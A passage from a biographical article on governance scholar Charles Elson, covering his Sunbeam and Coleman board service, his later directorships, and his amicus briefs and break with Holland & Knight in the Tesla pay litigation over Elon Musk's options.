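Elson stayed on the board and on its audit committee, which met 13 times in 1998. At the end of June, after Andersen refused to let Sunbeam reuse its opinion on the 1997 accounts, the committee began to review those accounts with help from a second accounting firm, Deloitte & Touche. In October Sunbeam restated its results for six quarters. The celebrated profit for 1997 became an operating loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sunbeam’s 1997 ‘Profit’ Was Actually a Loss*. Sunbeam was in bankruptcy proceedings by the time the SEC brought charges. The SEC later obtained final judgments against Dunlap and Kersh. Without admitting or denying wrongdoing, Dunlap agreed to pay $500,000 and never again to serve as an officer or director of a public company.

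Elson also served on a four-member special committee that dealt with Ronald Perelman, the financier who had sold Coleman to Sunbeam largely for shares. Perelman's company threatened to sue when the shares collapsed in value. In August 1998 it gave up its claims and agreed to supply managers, in return for the right to buy 23 million Sunbeam shares at $7 each over five years, as CNNfn's *Sunbeam allays Perelman* (1998) reported. This may have been the cheapest way to settle the dispute, but it came at the expense of other shareholders, whose stakes would shrink if Perelman used the right.

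Sunbeam paid Elson $35,000 for his work on the special committee. From the 1999 annual meeting, it also planned to pay outside directors $10,000 a year and $1,000 for each board or committee meeting, in addition to their yearly grant of 1,500 shares. With as many meetings as in 1998, when the board met 17 times and the audit committee 13 times, a director in Elson's position would have earned about $40,000 in cash, while the shares were worth less than $10,500. The board had moved far from the stock-only pay that Elson recommended, although the extra meetings took real work and stock in a failing company may not attract good directors.

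### Other boards

Elson joined Coleman's board on March 30, 1998, the day Sunbeam took control of the company, and served during the worst of the Sunbeam crisis. He left on June 24, eleven days after Dunlap's dismissal. He had also been a director of Circon, a medical manufacturer, since October 1997, when U.S. Surgical was trying to take it over. He therefore served on the boards of Sunbeam, Coleman and Circon at the same time, while also teaching.

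By May 1999 he had left Circon's board and joined Nuevo Energy's, an oil and gas producer. He has since been a director of the car-parts retailer AutoZone, the funeral company Alderwoods Group, the restaurant and food company Bob Evans Farms, and HealthSouth, a hospital company later renamed Encompass Health.

Elson's most recent known board seats are at Enhabit, a home health and hospice company that separated from Encompass in 2022, and Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. The Conference Board's undated profile, *Charles M. Elson*, lists him as a current member of both boards, but it also describes him as a consultant to Holland & Knight, which he left in May 2024. The profile is good evidence that he has held both seats, but he may have left one or both by late 2026.

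## The Tesla pay case and public work since retirement

Elson kept writing about boards after he left the Weinberg Center. In March 2025 he wrote about changes to Delaware's corporate law for *Directors & Boards*. *Professor Charles M. Elson's Motion for Leave to Participate as Amicus Curiae* (2024) describes him as vice chairman of the American Bar Association's business-law committee on corporate governance and a member of the American Law Institute, which publishes summaries of the law that judges often follow. His most prominent work since retiring has been three amicus briefs (written arguments to a court from someone who is not a party to the case) in a lawsuit over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla.

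### The lawsuit

In January 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk, the chief executive, stock options in twelve parts. Each part would let him buy 1 percent of the company's shares at about their price at the time of the grant. He earned a part each time Tesla met one target for market value and another for revenue or profit. Tesla was then worth about $59 billion, and the market value targets ran from $100 billion to $650 billion. Shareholders approved the plan that March with 73 percent of the votes cast, not counting shares owned by Musk and his brother. By January 2023 Musk had earned every option, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025).

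Richard Tornetta, a Tesla shareholder, had sued Musk and the directors in June 2018. He brought a derivative suit, meaning that he sued on Tesla's behalf and any recovery would go to the company. In January 2024, after a five-day trial, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery ruled for him. She found that Musk had controlled the transaction, although he had only 21.9 percent of the votes. The directors therefore had to prove that both the plan's size and the way they had agreed to it were entirely fair to Tesla, and she held that they had failed. She found no sign of hard bargaining over the size of the grant, and shareholders had voted without knowing about some directors' ties to Musk. She ordered rescission, which cancels a transaction and returns both sides to where they were before it.

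### The first brief: what Musk already had at stake

Elson filed his first brief in *Tornetta v. Musk* in January 2023, before the ruling. He argued that companies began paying executives in stock to motivate professional managers, who would otherwise own little of the business. Musk, he said, was more like Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos, founders who already owned much of their companies. Each time Tesla's market value rose by $50 billion, Musk's existing shares would gain $10.95 billion. In a passage quoted by Dunshee (2023), Elson said the directors had to show that the extra reward would meaningfully change Musk's motivation, and had made no serious attempt to do so.

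The grant's terms give a rough idea of how much it added, assuming Tesla issued no other shares and met its revenue and profit targets on time.

| Rise in Tesla's market value | Gain on Musk's existing shares | Gain from the options |
|---|---|---|
| $59 billion to $100 billion | $9.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $300 billion to $350 billion | $11.0 billion | $5.4 billion |
| $600 billion to $650 billion | $11.0 billion | $11.4 billion |

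The options added almost nothing to what Musk stood to gain at first, but by the last step they doubled it. Elson's argument therefore depends on the claim that more money would hardly change the behavior of someone who would already make about $129 billion if Tesla reached the final target. That claim is plausible but hard to prove or disprove, so it mattered that the directors had the burden of proof.

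A better argument for the grant than the one about growth is that the options required Musk to stay in a leadership role. His shares would rise with Tesla whoever ran it, so he could have kept them and spent his time on his other companies. Keeping him in the role gives Tesla a reason to pay him something beyond the gains on his shares, although it doesn't explain why the amount had to be so large.

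Elson also asked the court to consider the effect on pay elsewhere, since other boards would compare their own executives' pay with Musk's. He and Ferrere had made the same objection to peer groups. McCormick called the brief "persuasive" and relied on it in her opinion. Like Elson, she calculated that Musk would gain more than $10 billion from each $50 billion rise in Tesla's market value.

### The second brief: a vote after the trial

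Tesla's board responded by asking shareholders to approve the same options again. Shareholder approval of a board's act after the fact is called ratification. A month before the vote, Elson argued in *Proposed Amicus Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Charles M. Elson*, dated May 13, 2024, that no result of the vote could undo the judgment.

Tesla had cited Section 204 of Delaware's corporate statute, which lets companies repair acts they carried out without the proper formalities. Elson replied that the section deals with technical defects and cannot excuse directors who have breached their duties. Two of the law firms representing Tesla had said much the same when Delaware adopted the section. Elson counted 32 decisions that cited it, and no court had considered using it as Tesla proposed in any of them.

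Courts also recognize ratification as a defense apart from the statute, but defendants have to raise it in time, and the defendants in this case waited until after they had lost. Elson thought that allowing it would encourage boards to mislead shareholders, because a board that got caught could just tell the truth and hold another vote.

He went further and called the revived award a gift. The court had canceled the options and Musk had already done the work, so Tesla would give him shares and get nothing new in return. Under Delaware law, a gift of company assets needs the approval of every shareholder, which is practically impossible at a company of Tesla's size.

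Elson argued that even if the court rejected all of this, a vote alone was not enough to uphold a deal with a controlling shareholder. At most, the vote would require Tornetta to prove that the deal was unfair, instead of requiring the directors to prove that it was fair. For a court to apply the more lenient business judgment rule, an independent committee must also negotiate the deal. Tesla had formed a committee in 2024, but its only member, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, neither renegotiated the options nor judged whether they were fair.

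On June 13 a majority of the shares not tied to Musk voted for the options. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges Delaware Supreme Court To Restore Shareholder Democracy* (2025) put that majority at 72 percent and argued that informed shareholders, not judges, should make the final decision.

A group of corporate lawyers and academics made the most thorough case against Elson's position in the *Brief of Current and Retired Practitioners and Professors as Amici Curiae* (2025). They said Delaware courts had deferred to shareholders on executive pay for nearly 75 years. Courts are suspicious of controlling shareholders because those shareholders can retaliate against opponents, but Musk, with 21.9 percent of the votes, could not replace the board. In the group's view, McCormick had really found that the directors were not independent of Musk, a problem shareholders can normally cure by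 voting.

This reply is strong on control but weaker on timing, because it doesn't remove the incentive to mislead shareholders first and correct the record only after losing in court. But shareholders who voted in 2024 knew far more than those who voted in 2018. Tesla had sent them McCormick's entire opinion, including her findings against the directors. They also knew that Tesla had met the targets, so they were deciding whether to pay for results they already had. Elson's position would have overridden their vote even if they understood all of this and still wanted to pay.

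Tesla asked McCormick not to accept the brief, arguing that Elson had filed too early and wanted to disparage the board before the vote. By July the defendants had asked her to give effect to the vote, so McCormick (2024), in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk, et al*, found the brief relevant. She also saw no improper motive and called Elson "a leading authority on Delaware law".

In December 2024 she refused to change her ruling. She held that the defendants had raised ratification too late, that the vote could not cure a deal with a controlling shareholder, and that Tesla had again misled the voters, this time about the law. Elson had argued all three points, but Tornetta's lawyers also opposed the vote, so it is hard to say how much his brief contributed. When the Supreme Court later described her reasons, it did not include the gift argument.

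### The break with Holland & Knight

The second brief ended Elson's nearly 30 years of consulting for the law firm Holland & Knight. His lawyers sent the brief to the parties early on Friday, May 10, 2024. By Elson's account, one of Tesla's lawyers called to say that Elson might have a conflict of interest and asked his lawyers to wait. Holland & Knight then emailed him that it represented Tesla in other matters and that Tesla had threatened to fire the firm if he filed. He resigned on Monday morning and filed the brief the same day.

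Elson said Musk, acting through Tesla, was using the supposed conflict as a cover to bully a law professor. He said he was not working as a lawyer at the firm or representing anyone in the case. He was also defending a judgment in Tesla's favor, since Tornetta had sued on the company's behalf. Tesla had not objected to his first brief.

Tesla's lawyer Rudolf Koch denied that Musk had any part in the conversation. He wrote to McCormick that it was not "appalling" or "bullying" to tell an outside law firm about a possible conflict, or for a firm to insist that its lawyers and consultants meet their ethical duties. Above the Law's *Tesla Admits To Bullying Outside Counsel* (2024), which printed the reply, sided with Elson and argued that Tesla had half admitted the charge. Holland & Knight denied that Tesla had pressured it. According to Above the Law, the firm told Reuters it had decided independently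 that Elson's plan was inconsistent with its obligations.

Both sides agree that Tesla raised the matter, but they disagree about whether it made a threat. If the email said what Elson reported, the firm's denial is hard to accept, but he described the email in his filing without attaching it. His point about the first brief is also weaker than it looks, because the federal discrimination suit in which Holland & Knight was defending Tesla began later in 2023, so Tesla may have had less reason to object that January.

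Elson's claim to be on Tesla's side is correct in law, because the judgment saved the company from issuing a huge number of shares. But Tesla's board wanted the judgment reversed, and a law firm might reasonably not want a paid consultant arguing against a client's board. That would be a business reason to part with him, even if no ethical rule required it.

Holland & Knight left the discrimination case that August, after the lawyers running it moved to Polsinelli and took Tesla's work with them. Bloomberg Law's *Holland & Knight Quits Tesla EEOC Case After Polsinelli Exodus* (2024) cited two people who thought the dispute over Elson had probably contributed to the lawyers' move.

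### The third brief: threats to leave Delaware

Within an hour of McCormick's first ruling, Musk told his followers on social media never to incorporate in Delaware. He later called her corrupt and said she was an activist posing as a judge. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas. When the case reached the Delaware Supreme Court, several groups supporting Musk warned that other companies would also leave Delaware unless the court reversed her.

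Elson (2025) answered on May 19, in *Amicus Curiae Brief of Charles M. Elson in Support of Appellee*, that losing litigants had made such threats before. In 1988 Chancellor William Allen, who later had the idea for the center that Elson ran, ruled that Interco's board could not keep blocking an all-cash takeover offer. Martin Lipton, who had advised the board, wrote to clients that it was perhaps time to leave Delaware. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected Allen's approach the next year. Elson saw no evidence that the threats had caused this, but some observers believed they had, and he thought their belief was enough to keep litigants using the tactic.

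He argued that companies choose Delaware because its courts apply the same law to everyone, however powerful. His example was Musk's attempt to back out of buying Twitter in 2022. Some commentators had wondered whether the Court of Chancery would dare to order Musk to complete the purchase. Musk agreed to pay the original price, and Elson took this as a sign that Musk expected the court to enforce the deal. Elson argued that if the Delaware Supreme Court changed the law to protect one man's pay, other companies would have less reason to trust it.

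Whether reversal required a change in the law was disputed. Elson cited a January 2025 ruling involving the software company Oracle, in which the Supreme Court said that a minority shareholder can be a controller by actually controlling a specific transaction. The *Brief of Current and Retired Practitioners and Professors as Amici Curiae* cited a 2023 decision in another case about Musk, in which the court left open whether someone with about 22 percent of the votes and great influence over management should count as a controller. Elson was right that McCormick had not invented the idea of control over one transaction, but he overstated how settled its application to Musk was.

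The lawyers and academics also said they did not endorse Musk's attacks on the judiciary. Sequoia Capital (2025), a venture capital firm, argued that treating a founder with a 21.9 percent stake as a controller would discourage founder-led innovation. Neither argument depends on Musk's threats, so a court could have accepted either without giving in to him.

By then Delaware had changed much of the law. Under Senate Bill 21, passed in March 2025, a shareholder with less than a third of the votes cannot be a controller unless they can elect most of the board, so Musk's 21.9 percent would not have been enough. According to the law firm WSGR, the changes also make it easier for independent directors to show that they have no conflict and give companies clearer rules for approving conflicted deals. WSGR said that a constitutional challenge was before the Delaware Supreme Court in late 2025 and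 was unlikely to succeed.

Elson said the bill, if constitutional, rewrote much of Delaware's corporate law. It did not apply to lawsuits already under way. He therefore thought the Tesla ruling would matter less as a precedent than as a sign of whether the court could be pressured.

Elson wrote in 2018 that Delaware built its whole approach on protecting investors, and that investors sought this out. By that standard, a law that makes it harder for shareholders to sue could damage the state's standing. But boards usually decide when to propose a move to another state, and Tesla's shareholders approved the company's move, so Delaware could lose companies even if it keeps investors' respect.

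### The Supreme Court's ruling

On December 19, 2025, the Supreme Court reinstated Musk's options and awarded Tornetta $1 in nominal damages. The justices disagreed about whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties, but they agreed that rescission was the wrong remedy and decided the case on that ground alone. O'Connell (2025) reported in *Current Month (December 2025)* that the ruling also reduced the fee for Tornetta's lawyers from $345 million to $54.5 million.

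Rescission has to put both sides back where they started, but Musk's six years of work could not be returned to him. McCormick had thought the rise in the value of Musk's existing shares was enough reward. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that those shares were a "powerful incentive", but held that they were not what Tesla had promised him for meeting the new targets. It also said that Tornetta had to propose a workable remedy, and that McCormick had been wrong to blame the directors for not suggesting one. Tornetta had dropped his alternatives to full rescission.

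This makes Elson's first brief less relevant to the outcome but doesn't refute it. He had asked whether Musk needed more stock to work hard, which is a good question for a board deciding what to offer. Once Musk had done the work under a contract, the court asked what Tesla owed him for it. An offer can be binding even if the board didn't need to make it. Elson's argument might have counted for more if Tornetta had asked the court to cut the award to a fair size.

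The ruling also undercuts the gift argument, which assumed that McCormick had validly canceled the options. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) notes that the court avoided deciding whether the plan was fair or whether the 2024 vote had ratified it. The Delaware Supreme Court has therefore not ruled on the second brief's other arguments.

The court rejected the main request in Elson's third brief, to affirm the judgment, but it did not adopt the new rules on control and ratification that he had warned against. Bell, Kristy and Grasso, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*, complained that it had left many questions about control and ratification unanswered. *Super Size My Equity* (2026), a post on an executive-pay blog, quotes lawyers at Fried Frank who read the decision as implicit approval of enormous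 awards. That reading seems too strong, because the justices did not rule on fairness, though boards may well be bolder now that Musk has kept his options.

### Stock for directors and stock for Musk

Elson opposed Musk's stock award at Tesla after spending 30 years urging companies to pay directors in stock. The two positions are fairly consistent. He wanted directors to have enough at stake to challenge the chief executive. Musk was the chief executive and already had a great deal at stake. Giving him more stock does nothing to make directors challenge him, and it can make him harder to remove.

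Musk received options, which would cost him nothing if Tesla failed, rather than the restricted stock that Elson wanted for directors. But the plan required him to hold the shares for five years after he bought them, which is closer to what Elson recommended.

His treatment of Wilson-Thompson is harder to reconcile with his earlier work. Elson questioned her independence partly because she had made about $62 million from stock awards for serving on Tesla's board, a meaningful part of her net worth. In the 1990s he had argued that directors with a lot of stock would be better monitors. Owning shares does give a director a reason to protect the company, but the prospect of more awards that large also gives her a reason to keep her seat by avoiding a fight with the chief executive.

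Elson's original plan mostly avoided this problem because it assumed ordinary fees. A director earning $40,000 a year in stock has little to lose by leaving. Tesla's yearly awards were so valuable that they could work like the pensions he had wanted to abolish. His argument about Wilson-Thompson implies that stock can also compromise a director's independence if a company pays enough of it.
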